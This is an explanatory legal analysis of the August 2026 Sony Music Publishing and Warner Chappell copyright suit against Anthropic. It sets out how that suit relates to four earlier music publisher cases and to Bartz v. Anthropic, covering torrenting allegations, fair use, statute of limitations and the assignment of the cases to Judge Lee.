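# How the August 2026 Sony and Warner Chappell suit relates to other music publisher cases against Anthropic

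## The five music publisher suits against Anthropic

On 28 August 2026 Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music, the song-publishing arms of two of the three major music companies, sued the AI company Anthropic in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Their *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) accuses Anthropic of pirating, scraping and copying their lyrics and sheet music to train Claude, its family of language models. It also names two of Anthropic's founders, chief executive Dario Amodei and Benjamin Mann, as defendants. Four suits by other music publishers were already pending against the company in the same district.

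The new suit is a separate case from those four. It closely resembles the suit that Universal, Concord and ABKCO filed in January 2026. Both have the same three defendants, the same lead law firm and the same core allegation that Anthropic downloaded songbooks from pirate libraries. These similarities make the new suit a natural candidate for transfer to Judge Eumi K. Lee, who presides over the January case and two others, but no transfer has become public.

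On 4 November 2026, a judge dismissed the publishers' claims over more than 20,000 songs in the January case but allowed them to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. The ruling may not cover the whole suit, because Anthropic and Amodei had challenged only parts of it in their motions of 3 August, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit*. Anthropic challenged, among other things, the claim that Claude reproduces lyrics in its answers, and Amodei challenged the claim of direct infringement against him. Judges seldom dismiss more than defendants ask them to, so the claim that Anthropic itself pirated songbooks probably survives. Sony and Warner plead much the same claims and can expect much the same objections.

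Judge Lee has heard argument in the oldest case, filed in 2023, on whether training Claude on lyrics is lawful. On 21 October she seemed open to Anthropic's fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. Nine days later she called the company's arguments "slippery", according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. She had not ruled by early November.

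There may also be more than five suits by now. By late October a "music holdings company" had brought a similar suit over its catalogue, according to Law360's *Music Co. Accuses Anthropic Of Training Claude On Catalog*.

### The cases and their judges

Anthropic's lawyers refer to the two suits by Universal, Concord and ABKCO as *Concord I* (the 2023 case) and *Concord II* (the January 2026 case).

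| Case | Filed | Plaintiffs | Defendants | Works | Law firm | First judge | Present judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 case | October 2023, in Nashville | Eight companies from the Universal, Concord and ABKCO groups | Anthropic | 499 | Oppenheim + Zebrak (lead) | Waverly D. Crenshaw Jr (Tennessee) | Eumi K. Lee |
| January 2026 case | 28 January 2026 | A larger set of companies from the same groups | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | More than 20,000 | Oppenheim + Zebrak (lead) | Rita F. Lin | Eumi K. Lee |
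| BMG case | 17 March 2026 | BMG Rights Management (US) | Anthropic | 493 | Manatt, Phelps & Phillips | Alex G. Tse (magistrate judge) | Eumi K. Lee |
| Round Hill case | 17 August 2026 | Round Hill Music LP and five affiliates | Anthropic | 500 | Adams & Reese; Skaggs Faucette | Charles R. Breyer | Breyer at 31 August 2026; Anthropic had asked for a move to Lee |
| Sony and Warner case | 28 August 2026 | 24 Sony companies and 11 Warner companies | Anthropic, Amodei, Mann | "Tens of thousands" | Oppenheim + Zebrak; Pryor Cashman | Edward M. Chen | No transfer known |

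Judge Crenshaw transferred the 2023 case from Nashville to California in June 2024, according to the docket in Justia's *Concord Music Group, Inc. et al v. Anthropic PBC*. The other four began in California, where the court first assigned each to a different judge. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Related Case Order* (2026) moved the January 2026 case from Judge Lin to Judge Lee, and the BMG case then moved to her too. The BMG case is still at an early stage. Anthropic has asked her to dismiss part of it, and a hearing is set for 24 February 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

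The last two rows are less settled. Anthropic (2026) asked on 25 August for the Round Hill case to go to Judge Lee as well, and Round Hill Music (2026) opposed this three days later. On 31 August the litigation tracker ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026) still listed the case under Judge Breyer. The link between the Sony and Warner case and Judge Chen rests on a captioned photograph of him in Daily Journal's *Music publishers accuse Anthropic of pirating lyrics to train Claude* (2026). This is thin evidence, but it fits with new cases going first to whichever judge the court assigns.

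The suits vary widely in the number of works they cover. Axios' *Sony, Warner sue Anthropic, alleging "blatant theft" of intellectual property* (2026) contrasts the breadth of the new suit with BMG's 493 compositions. The new suit is much broader than three of the four earlier cases, but the January 2026 case is on a similar scale.

### What the publishers own and what they allege

A song usually carries two copyrights. One protects the musical composition, meaning the words and music as written, and a music publisher normally owns or administers it. The other protects a particular recording and usually belongs to a record label. Someone who types out the words of "Hallelujah" copies the composition but not a recording. All five suits concern compositions, and because Claude answers in text, the dispute is mostly about lyrics. By contrast, Sony's record company is suing Udio, an AI music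 generator, over 30,442 recordings, according to Complete Music Update's *The Sony and Warner music publishers finally get round to suing Anthropic* (2026).

Torrenting means downloading through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another instead of from a central server. A computer normally uploads the pieces it already has while it downloads the rest. Copyright owners have separate rights over copying and distributing a work, so Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music allege two violations for each torrented file. The files came from pirate libraries, which are large online collections of books offered without the copyright owners' permission. The suits repeatedly name two, Library Genesis (LibGen) and Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). Neither is a music site, but the publishers allege that the books Anthropic took from them included songbooks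 and sheet music.

Copyright management information, or CMI, is the identifying information attached to a work, such as its title, writer and copyright notice. US law penalises removing it only if the person did so intentionally and knew, or had reason to know, that the removal would help or hide infringement. Lawyers call these two mental requirements "double scienter". The publishers argue that Anthropic stripped out credits and notices as clutter when it cleaned text for training.

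Anthropic's main defence is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Courts weigh four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is "transformative", meaning that it adds a new purpose or character;
- the nature of the copied work;
- how much of the work the defendant took;
- the effect on the market for the work.

A court can find that some of a company's copying was fair use and some was not. ChannelNews' *Sony And Warner Sue Anthropic Over Alleged Music Piracy* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that "training generative AI models is a transformative fair use". The publishers' strongest argument is on the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market for the original work. Complete Music Update reported that the judge in a case authors brought against Meta accepted the fair use defence, but said the authors could have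 defeated it with better evidence that AI-generated text was diluting the market for their books. Sony and Warner now make that market dilution argument about lyrics.

The possible damages are large because copyright owners can claim statutory damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, without proving actual loss. The Copyright Act allows one award per work, however often the defendant copied it, so the total depends largely on the number of songs. At the maximum, the 499 songs in the 2023 case come to about $75 million, and 20,000 songs come to $3 billion. Sony and Warner also want up to $25,000 for each removal of copyright management information (CMI), according to Music Business Worldwide's *Now Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell sue Anthropic* (2026). A court can award far less than these maximums.

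### Stages of a case and ways of joining cases

In a motion to dismiss, a defendant argues that the plaintiff has no valid claim even if every fact in the complaint is true. If the judge agrees, the plaintiff is often allowed to revise the complaint. In the 2023 case, Judge Lee dismissed the publishers' claims over removed CMI and over secondary infringement (responsibility for infringement by others, here Claude's users), and the publishers rewrote them. In October 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) denied Anthropic's motion to dismiss the new version. The publishers in the January 2026 case now have the same chance to revise their claims.

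The 2023 case is years ahead of the others because it has reached the summary judgment stage. This stage follows discovery, when the parties exchange evidence. One side asks the judge to decide an issue without a trial because no material fact is in genuine dispute. The publishers filed Concord Music Group's *Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) on 23 March. PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that they want Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed the lyrics to all 499 songs, both by training Claude on them and in Claude's outputs, and that neither is fair use.

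Courts have several ways of handling overlapping suits. The mildest is to relate them, which assigns them to one judge but leaves each with its own complaint, schedule and judgment. In this district, cases can be related if they concern substantially the same parties, property, transaction or event, and if having separate judges would likely lead to burdensome duplication of work or conflicting results. Courts can go further and consolidate cases under Rule 42 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which joins them for a hearing, for trial or for all proceedings, but related cases may never be consolidated.

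Anthropic asked for an indefinite stay of the January 2026 case and did not get it. A stay pauses a case, often so that another can go first. In *Concord Music v. Anthropic* (2026), Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found that a long pause would more likely delay an overall resolution than speed it up.

### Bartz v. Anthropic and the discovery of the torrenting

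Much of what the newer suits allege about piracy comes from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case about books that a group of authors filed in the same district in 2024. Anthropic argued that the case belonged with the publishers' 2023 suit, but Judge Lee found the two unrelated, and *Bartz* went ahead before Judge William Alsup. Round Hill Music later reminded Judge Lee of her finding.

In June 2025 Alsup ruled that training Claude on the books was fair use but that building a permanent central library out of pirated copies was not. He treated the library and the training as distinct uses, so Complete Music Update simplified the ruling a little when it said the fair use defence works only for a company that starts with legitimate copies. The distinction is valuable to music publishers because a claim about how Anthropic obtained a songbook can succeed even if a claim about training on it fails.

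Anthropic settled with the authors that September for $1.5 billion. The settlement covers 482,460 books, or about $3,100 each, a small fraction of the $150,000 ceiling. Anthropic agreed to four instalments: $300 million by 2 October 2025, another $300 million after final approval, and $450 million in each of September 2026 and September 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *News April 06 2026* (2026). The authors gave up claims over copying up to 25 August 2025 but kept any claims over future training and over what Claude produces.

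Alsup gave preliminary approval on 25 September 2025. Final approval was still pending that December, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Continue to Dominate California IP Litigation in 2026* (2025). By April 2026, authors and publishers had claimed 91.3% of the eligible books, and 41 objections were on file. The case had also been reassigned to Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín after Alsup moved to inactive status, according to AI Law Wiki.

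The settlement gave the music publishers nothing for their lyrics claims, but the litigation produced findings they could use. Judge Alsup found that Mann had torrented at least five million books from LibGen in June 2021, and that Anthropic had taken at least two million more from PiLiMi in July 2022. Universal, Concord and ABKCO told Judge Lee that they had learned of the torrenting from Alsup's rulings, according to PayAuthors' *Judge denies music publishers' request to add BitTorrent claims* (2026). Anthropic replied that they had had enough time to discover it through ordinary discovery, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Piracy claims can't be added to music publishers' copyright case against Anthropic*. In October 2025, Lee refused to let the publishers add the torrenting claims to the 2023 case, and they filed the January 2026 suit instead.

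According to Music Business Worldwide, Sony and Warner Chappell also quote internal Anthropic documents unsealed in *Bartz*, including one in which Mann called LibGen "sketchy AF".

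## Why Sony and Warner filed their own suit

Sony and Warner give no reason in their complaint for suing separately. The publishers in the January 2026 case explained that they filed a second suit because Judge Lee had refused to let them add torrenting claims to the 2023 case. Her refusal also shows why new plaintiffs could not join the 2023 case, but not why Sony and Warner stayed out of the January case, which was still at an early stage. The most likely reason is that they could file a new complaint without permission and keep control of their own claims, and the court could still assign the case to the same judge.

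### The refused amendment and the January 2026 case

Universal, Concord and ABKCO asked to amend their 2023 complaint on 11 August 2025, less than four weeks after Judge Alsup described Anthropic's torrenting in a *Bartz* ruling of 17 July. Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) proposed adding the torrenting to the publishers' existing claim that Anthropic copied their lyrics, bringing a new claim that it distributed the lyrics by uploading them, and lengthening the list of songs. The publishers said LibGen held well over a thousand songbooks, pieces of sheet music and similar books, including sheet music for "Tiny Dancer" and "A Thousand Miles".

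The deadline for amendments had passed on 2 December 2024. Under Rule 16 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party that misses the deadline must show "good cause" to amend, which depends mainly on whether it was diligent. The publishers blamed Anthropic for the delay. In March 2024 they had asked the company to identify every dataset used to train Claude, and it did not mention torrenting in its first answer or in either of its two amended answers. They also pointed to a case against Meta, in which Judge Vince Chhabria had let authors add similar BitTorrent claims.

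Anthropic replied that the publishers had known enough for a year. *Defendant's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for Leave to File Second Amended Complaint* (2025) cites the original complaint in *Bartz*, filed on 19 August 2024, in which authors accused Anthropic of taking books from LibGen and noted that such collections circulate through BitTorrent. The publishers had cited those same paragraphs soon afterwards, when they argued that *Bartz* was too different from their own case to share a judge. They had also quoted an internal Anthropic document that mentions LibGen several times. On the dataset question, Anthropic said it had named the three sources most likely to contain lyrics and that checking all the others would have been an enormous burden.

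The publishers' best answer was that the authors' complaint never said Anthropic itself had used BitTorrent. The passages Anthropic quoted fit that answer, because they describe how pirate libraries circulate, not how Anthropic downloaded from them. But the answer supports only the uploading claim. The publishers could have checked in 2024 whether LibGen contained songbooks, and Anthropic noted that they did so within weeks in 2025.

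Anthropic also argued that the changes would "fundamentally transform" the case. Discovery had run for 19 months and had eight weeks left. The publishers might add thousands of songs, and Anthropic said they had struggled to document the 499 they already had. The uploading claim would need new experts because the *Bartz* plaintiffs had complained only of downloading.

Judge Lee denied the motion from the bench on 8 October 2025. "I don't see any diligence in terms of exploring this theory," she said, according to *Anthropic won't face US claims over shadow libraries from music publishers* (Miller, 2025). Her written order simply denies the motion for the reasons she stated in court, as PayAuthors notes. Lack of diligence is the only ground reported in press accounts of the hearing, so there is no sign that she accepted the argument about transforming the case.

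Judge Lee did extend fact discovery by three weeks, to 12 November 2025, but warned that she was not inclined to extend it again, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *No Bartz II. Judge Lee rejects Concord Music's request to amend complaint* (2025). *No Bartz II* (2025) reports that within days Anthropic also won an order barring deposition questions about torrenting and pirate libraries. The publishers could no longer pursue the subject in the 2023 case, even as background.

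In a September 2025 filing, the publishers warned that if the judge refused their request, they would have to bring a separate action, which would split "closely related factual and legal claims", according to Bloomberg Law's *Music Firms Threaten Anthropic With New Suit Including Piracy Claim* (2025). They filed that action on 28 January 2026. Their complaint said they were suing separately because Anthropic had argued that torrenting would "fundamentally transform" the first case. Apart from piracy, the publishers also wanted to sue over the training of new Claude models, three of which Anthropic had released between September and November 2025.

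The publishers' strongest argument for separate suits, based on their public statements, is that they tried to keep the dispute in one case and Anthropic successfully opposed them. Anthropic then asked the court in March 2026 to pause the second suit, arguing that it repeated the "same infringement theories already being litigated", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026). Anthropic can fairly answer that its objection concerned the training claims, which do overlap, and that the publishers would not have needed a second suit over torrenting if they had investigated sooner.

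Sony and Warner would have faced worse odds in the 2023 case, and the deadline for adding parties to it had passed on 2 December 2024, almost 21 months before they sued. Fact discovery had closed, and the existing publishers had asked for summary judgment. Sony and Warner would have had to prove who owns each of their tens of thousands of songs, and the existing publishers, who were waiting for a ruling on 499 songs, had little reason to accept the delay.

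### What Sony and Warner say in their complaint

Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell Music do not explain in their 48-page complaint why they sued separately or why they waited until August 2026. They also don't mention a tolling agreement (a deal to pause the time limit on a claim) or say when they learned of the torrenting. These omissions reveal little, because plaintiffs don't have to justify in a complaint why they stayed out of someone else's case. The publishers could have a tolling agreement and might mention it only if Anthropic argued that they had sued too late.

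Sony and Warner rely heavily on the earlier cases for evidence, citing filings from *Bartz* and from both suits by Universal, Concord and ABKCO. The most useful is probably Benjamin Mann's answer in the January case. Mann admitted that he and Dario Amodei had discussed acquiring LibGen and that Amodei approved, which supports the claims against both men. Sony and Warner also cite the 2023 case for examples of Claude reproducing lyrics from six songs they partly own, including "Uptown Funk" and "California Gurls".

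Sony and Warner could use all of this without joining either case because it was in public court files. Complete Music Update calls them "pretty late to the Anthropic litigation party". Filing later let them build on nearly three years of other publishers' work.

### Whether they could have joined the January case

Under the Copyright Act, only the owner of an exclusive right in a work can sue over it. Universal cannot collect damages for a song that belongs wholly to Sony, so Sony and Warner had to be plaintiffs in some case if they wanted compensation. They did not need a separate case, because rival owners can sue together, as the 35 companies from two competing groups do in this complaint.

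Under Rule 20, plaintiffs can share a case if their claims arise from the same transaction or series of transactions and raise a common question of law or fact. The torrenting claims would probably meet this standard, because Sony and Warner complain of the same downloads in June 2021 and July 2022 as the January plaintiffs. Joining the January case would have been harder because its plaintiffs had already amended their complaint once, so adding new plaintiffs would normally have required the defendants' consent or Judge Lee's permission. Judges give permission freely at an early stage, but Anthropic could have objected, much as it did in 2025, that tens of thousands of extra songs would slow the case down.

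Sony and Warner could also have asked to intervene, which lets an outsider join a case on its own initiative. Under Rule 24, an outsider can intervene as of right if, among other things, the outcome might impair its ability to protect its interests. Sony and Warner would have struggled to show this, since a ruling on Universal's songs leaves them free to sue over theirs. Without that right, an outsider needs only a common question of law or fact, but the judge can refuse and must consider whether intervention would delay the case or prejudice the existing parties.

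A new complaint avoided all of this. Sony and Warner could also expect the court to relate their case to the January one, which would bring them before Judge Lee without a dispute over joinder. They would then get much of the benefit of a joint case, because one judge would learn the facts once and could set compatible schedules. The January plaintiffs would also not have to wait while Anthropic examined another large catalogue. These are good reasons for a separate filing, but they are inferences, as neither company offers them in the complaint.

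Filing separately, however, means Anthropic must answer a second complaint about the same downloads. Unless the court does more than relate the cases, two juries could hear the same evidence about LibGen and reach different verdicts.

Sony and Warner may have had another reason to file separately. Under claim preclusion, a party that has litigated a claim to final judgment generally cannot sue the same opponent again over another part of it. After the October 2025 ruling, ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) asked whether this would block Universal, Concord and ABKCO from suing over torrenting, since it could be seen as a new theory within the same claim. The 2023 case has not reached final judgment, and those three publishers can reply that torrenting in 2021 and training later models are different events. Sony and Warner should not face this problem, because they were never parties to the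 2023 case. They could have raised that defence in a joint complaint too, but they would have shared a schedule with plaintiffs who might have to spend months arguing about preclusion.

### Control over licensing and settlement

A separate case also gives Sony and Warner more control over any deal. The two publishers say that they have licensed their songs to AI companies for use on platforms that compete with Anthropic's, and that Anthropic has never asked them for a licence. They count lost licence fees among their injuries. For them, suing is partly a way to negotiate a price, and a settlement with Anthropic could influence what its rivals pay later.

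Joining a case with other publishers would have tied Sony and Warner to those companies' decisions about timing, experts and which songs to put forward first, though each could still have settled on its own. The music companies do not always agree on strategy. According to Complete Music Update, Warner Music has a deal with Suno, an AI music generator that Universal and Sony are suing.

But Sony and Warner take different approaches to Suno, yet they filed a single complaint against Anthropic. They also hired Oppenheim + Zebrak, the firm that leads both earlier suits by Universal, Concord and ABKCO. If independence had been their main concern, they would more likely have sued separately or chosen different lead lawyers.

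### The three-year limit

A copyright owner has three years to sue after a claim accrues. If the claims accrued when the torrenting happened, the deadline passed in June 2024 for LibGen and in July 2025 for PiLiMi. The torrenting claims in both the January and August 2026 suits would then be too late.

The publishers therefore need the discovery rule, under which the clock starts when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. Federal courts in California apply this rule to copyright claims. The outcome depends on which event a court treats as the start:

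| Possible start of the clock | Deadline to sue | Sony and Warner's suit of 28 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LibGen torrenting, June 2021 | June 2024 | More than two years late |
| PiLiMi torrenting, July 2022 | July 2025 | About 13 months late |
| Authors' complaint in *Bartz*, 19 August 2024 | 19 August 2027 | In time |
| Judge Alsup's ruling on the torrenting, 17 July 2025 | 17 July 2028 | In time |

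In October 2025, Anthropic persuaded Judge Lee that the publishers should have investigated after August 2024. That argument would not help it here, because a limitations period that began then would still have had almost a year to run when Sony and Warner sued. Anthropic would have to show that Sony and Warner should have discovered the torrenting before 28 August 2023. That looks difficult, because the authors filed their complaint almost a year after that date and Anthropic did not disclose the details of its training data.

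One piece of evidence that could count against Sony and Warner predates that cutoff by nine days. In its 2025 filing, Anthropic cited an article about pirated books and AI that *The Atlantic* published on 19 August 2023. But Anthropic cited it to show that pirate collections circulate through BitTorrent, and a music publisher could not have learned from that fact that Anthropic had downloaded LibGen files.

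In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that a copyright owner who discovers infringement late can recover damages however old the infringement is, as long as the claim is timely under the discovery rule. Sherman Nealy, who co-founded a small Florida record label, had sued Warner Chappell in 2018 over uses of his music going back to 2008. Warner Chappell argued that he could collect damages only for the last three years. The ruling could now benefit Warner Chappell, which can seek full damages for torrenting that took place five years before it sued if the discovery rule applies.

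In *Nealy*, the Supreme Court only assumed that the discovery rule exists in copyright law, because the parties had not raised that question. Three justices dissented, saying the rule almost certainly does not apply to ordinary copyright claims. Judge Lee has to follow the Ninth Circuit, which accepts the rule, but Anthropic could preserve the point for a later appeal. If Anthropic eventually won on that point, the torrenting claims in both 2026 suits would fail.

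The training claims are much less likely to be too late, because the time limit for suing runs separately for each new act of infringement. This is one reason Sony and Warner describe the training of every Claude model as a new act of copying. They list 16 public models, and Anthropic released only Claude 1 and Claude 2 more than three years before the suit.

Claims over older downloads, outside the torrenting claims, may be more vulnerable to the argument that they were filed too late. Sony and Warner allege that Mann downloaded Books3, a collection of pirated books, in early 2021. They also cite a paper that Anthropic published in December 2021 as an admission that it trained on The Pile, a public dataset that includes Books3. Anthropic could argue that a diligent publisher would have read the paper and sued by the end of 2024. If that argument succeeded, Sony and Warner would have to rely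 on later copies of the same material, such as those they say Anthropic made to train newer models.

### The Bartz settlement and songbooks

The $1.5 billion settlement probably did not release Sony and Warner's claims. It covers owners of the right to reproduce particular books and releases only claims over the books on its list, so most songs in the new suit would fall outside it. Sony and Warner mention the settlement only to argue that it was too small to deter a company of Anthropic's size.

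A songbook on the list would be a harder case, because its publisher might be a sheet music company that holds a licence to print the songs, while Sony or Warner owns the compositions. The sheet music company could give up its own claim over the book, but not rights in compositions it does not own. Anthropic's best argument would be that Sony or Warner partly owned the right to reproduce the book, which made it a member of the settlement class, and that it had not opted out. Even if that argument succeeded, it would affect only past copying of the listed songbooks.

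### Why August 2026

On the most plausible readings of the discovery rule, Sony and Warner had until August 2027 or later to sue, so the time limit does not explain why they filed in August 2026. Several other things had just changed in their favour. Mann's admission about Amodei was recent, and newly unsealed filings in *Bartz* gave them material about Anthropic's book scanning. The scanning programme, Project Panama, had caused a public backlash in August, according to Fortune (2026). Round Hill had sued on 17 August. Judge Lee had not yet ruled on fair use in the 2023 case, and a ruling for Anthropic would have made a new suit over training look much weaker.

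The one good reason to wait was that Sony and Warner could have used the November ruling in the January case to avoid any flaws the judge found in that complaint. Anthropic and Amodei had asked the court on 3 August to dismiss parts of the January case. The publishers in that case responded on 31 August, three days after Sony and Warner sued, and called the objections "thin challenges", according to Law360's *Music Publishers Fight To Keep $3B Anthropic IP Case Alive*. But Sony and Warner lost little by suing before the ruling, since a plaintiff can normally amend once without permission soon after the defendant moves to dismiss.

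Anthropic's planned share offering may also have influenced the timing. Sony and Warner twice cite a 13 August *Forbes* report that Anthropic was aiming for an October offering at a valuation of $2 trillion. A company about to sell shares must disclose major lawsuits to investors and has an incentive to settle them. Anthropic filed an amended S-1, the registration document for a US share sale, in November, so any pressure to settle probably lasted beyond October.

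But the evidence for this motive is thin. Sony and Warner use the valuation to argue that $1.5 billion was too little to deter Anthropic, and they would have argued this whatever their reasons for suing in August. The offering also gave them less leverage than it appears from the headline figures, because even the $3 billion maximum for 20,000 songs is only 0.15% of $2 trillion, and Anthropic already faced a claim of that size in the January case.

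## Anthropic's case for one judge and Round Hill's case against it

A local court rule sets out when separate suits should share a judge, and the fullest argument over it concerned Round Hill's suit rather than Sony and Warner's. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that every publisher's case depends on how it built Claude, so one judge should learn those facts once. Round Hill replied that its suit had more in common with one it had filed the same day, over the same songs, against the AI music generator Suno. Anthropic had the better argument, because evidence about Claude would be of little use in a case about Suno. Its reasoning applies even more strongly to Sony and Warner, because they sued the same three defendants that the January plaintiffs did.

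### The test in Civil Local Rule 3-12

The *Civil Local Rules* of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treat cases as related if they concern "substantially the same parties, property, transaction, or event" and separate judges would be likely to duplicate work or reach conflicting results. Because the first requirement uses "or", a close match on the event could be enough to meet it, even if the plaintiffs and songs differ.

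A party that believes its case may be related to another must promptly file a motion in the lowest-numbered case. A judge can also refer the question. That case's judge then has 14 days after responses are due to decide, and if she finds the cases related, the clerk moves the later ones to her. The 2023 case has the lowest number among the publishers' suits, so the decision belonged to Judge Lee.

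Round Hill used this procedure first, asking Judge Breyer on 20 August to relate its Anthropic suit to its suit against Suno and Bright Data, a company that sells data-scraping services. Anthropic opposed this and wanted Breyer to leave the question to Judge Lee (Anthropic, 2026). On 25 August Anthropic filed its own motion before Lee, so two judges had competing requests about the same case.

### Shared conduct or shared songs

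Anthropic based its motion on the similarities between the complaints. Round Hill, BMG and the publishers in both Concord cases all allege that Anthropic took lyrics from Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and from The Pile, including its YouTube subtitles. They also allege that it stripped out copyright notices with Newspaper, a program that extracts the main text of a web page, and they quote the same phrases, "boilerplate" and "useless junk", as Anthropic's view of those notices. All of them dispute how well Claude's guardrails against reproducing lyrics work. Every complaint except the one from 2023 also makes an allegation about torrented books.

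Anthropic argued that all four cases would need the same discovery. It said that most of the discovery in the 2023 case had concerned the technical process of training Claude, not the copyrights in particular songs. It conceded that Round Hill's 500 songs were different from the 22,223 in the three earlier cases, but argued that property could be "substantially the same" without being identical. Its precedents included *JaM Cellars v. Wine Group* (2020), in which a judge found two trademark cases related although the trademarks differed.

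Round Hill Music answered by taking a passage from Anthropic's motion, replacing "Anthropic" with "Suno" and arguing that every word still applied. It alleges that both companies took lyrics from similar places online, removed the credits, trained models on the words and then reproduced them. Its two complaints give the same example, James Brown's "I Got You (I Feel Good)". Its two suits also have the same plaintiffs and songs, while Anthropic could claim only that the songs were the same type of property. The two cases in *JaM Cellars* had the same parties and claims and differed only in the trademarks, "Butter" and "Jam".

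The substitution mainly shows that copyright complaints against AI companies follow a common pattern. Suno built its own models, so testimony from Anthropic's engineers about Claude would prove little about them. The main overlap between Round Hill's suits is the proof of who owns the 500 songs. That proof matters, and two judges could disagree about it, but Round Hill could assemble the documents once and use them in both cases.

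Anthropic's statements about discovery were also inconsistent. In March it told Judge Lee that discovery into ownership, past transfers and registration would be a heavy burden in the January case, but in August it described such matters as a small part of the work. The contradiction is only partial, because the January case covers more than 20,000 songs and in March Anthropic also listed training, outputs and guardrails among the subjects that would need expensive discovery.

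Anthropic has also grouped cases by its own conduct in other litigation. In a March notice in *Bartz*, Anthropic (2026) said that two suits by rightsholders who had opted out of the settlement were related to that case because they challenged the same use of books. It said it could not yet ask the judge to relate them because both suits also named seven other AI companies, which would bring "unrelated defenses" with them. It wanted the court to separate the claims against it first. The same reasoning would count against pairing Round Hill's suit with one against Suno.

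On 8 April the judge in *Bartz*, Martínez-Olguín (2026), warned Anthropic that she was "unlikely to relate the cases". By then *Bartz* was mostly about approving and administering a settlement, so there was less to gain from joining a new suit to it than from joining Round Hill's suit to active cases before Judge Lee.

### Judge Lee's earlier decisions on Bartz and BMG

Round Hill's best precedent was also *Bartz*. Judge Lee had found *Bartz* unrelated to the 2023 case, although Anthropic had made what Round Hill called almost identical arguments, including that it was the defendant in both. Round Hill said its own suit, like *Bartz*, involved different plaintiffs, works and facts. It argued that the reasons for keeping its suit separate from the Concord cases were even stronger, because the *Bartz* plaintiffs had no companion suit like the one against Suno.

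Anthropic did not mention *Bartz* in its motion, which it filed three days before Round Hill's opposition, but it had a good answer to it. *Bartz* was about books, while Round Hill's suit raises questions about lyrics that were already before Judge Lee, including whether Claude reproduces them and whether there is a market for licensing them to AI companies. The earlier finding shows that a shared defendant is not enough, but Round Hill's suit has much more than that in common with the Concord cases.

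Anthropic relied instead on the BMG case. Judge Lee had related it to the two Concord cases, and Anthropic argued that this proved suits by different music publishers can be related. Round Hill replied that nobody had opposed relating those cases, that BMG and Concord had merged the same month, and that the songs in the BMG case were also in the Concord cases. Round Hill also objected that Anthropic, which had stressed the shared songs at the time, now treated the identity of the songs as unimportant.

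This was a fair criticism, and it makes BMG a weaker precedent than Anthropic suggested. But it does not defeat the motion, because there can be good reasons to relate two cases besides shared songs.

Round Hill's own complaint had called the three earlier cases "related actions against Anthropic", and its cover sheet had listed them. The complaint also drew on evidence from both Concord cases for its allegations about guardrails and torrenting. Round Hill answered that the rule required it to flag any case that might be related and that it had flagged the Suno suit as well. That explains the cover sheet but not the use of evidence from the Concord cases, which supports Anthropic's claim that the cases depend on the same facts.

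### The head start of the 2023 case

The second part of the test, on duplication and conflicting results, matters more than the first, according to a 2012 decision that Anthropic cited. Judge Lee had worked on the 2023 case for two years and knew how Anthropic trained Claude, how its guardrails operated and what each side said about the market for lyrics. Another judge would have to learn all this and might reach a different conclusion on fair use, or on what Anthropic must have known and intended when it removed copyright notices.

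Round Hill replied that the 2023 case was too far ahead for the savings to be real. Anthropic relied heavily on *Pepper v. Apple* (2019), but the judge there had related three cases partly because they were all at a similar stage and had not begun substantial discovery. The 2023 case had reached summary judgment, while Round Hill's suits against Anthropic and Suno had started on the same day. Round Hill also noted that Anthropic had previously cited timing when it argued for relating *Bartz*, saying the 2023 case had "not yet begun discovery in earnest".

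Anthropic had largely answered this objection in advance. The January 2026 and BMG cases were still at the pleading stage, so Round Hill could share discovery with them even if it was too late to share it with the 2023 case. Anthropic also suggested that Judge Lee invite Round Hill to a 2 September conference on coordinating the earlier cases.

Round Hill's point about timing would be much stronger against consolidating the cases than against relating them. Related cases keep their own schedules, so Judge Lee could decide the 2023 case without waiting for Round Hill and then use what she had learned. Her long head start is a reason to send her the newer case. She sided with Anthropic, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Lee agrees with Anthropic’s position in relating Round Hill Music* (2026).

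### The arguments over the January 2026 case

The publishers in the January 2026 case took no position on whether it should go to Judge Lee. They raised the question on 2 February because the rule required it, as they explained in Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs’ Administrative Motion to Consider Whether Cases Should Be Related* (2026). Most of their motion describes differences from the 2023 case. Fewer than half of the parties were the same, fewer than 1% of the songs overlapped, and the claims about torrenting and newer Claude models would need separate evidence. The publishers also pointed out that Anthropic had kept torrenting out of discovery in the earlier case. Still, they accepted that the cases would share some legal issues and discovery.

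Anthropic wanted the two cases related. Relating them gave them only the same judge, whereas the amendment that Anthropic had defeated in 2025 would have put the torrenting claims into the 2023 case, with its schedule and trial. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Concord Music, Anthropic debate whether court should relate 2d lawsuit* therefore slightly overstates the similarity when it calls Anthropic's position ironic because relating the cases would produce nearly the same result as the amendment.

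Once Judge Lee had both cases, Anthropic (2026) asked her on 10 March to stay the newer one until the 2023 case was completely over or, failing that, until she had decided summary judgment and any appeal had ended. Judges in the Ninth Circuit considering such a request weigh the damage a stay might do, the hardship of going ahead, and whether waiting would simplify the issues.

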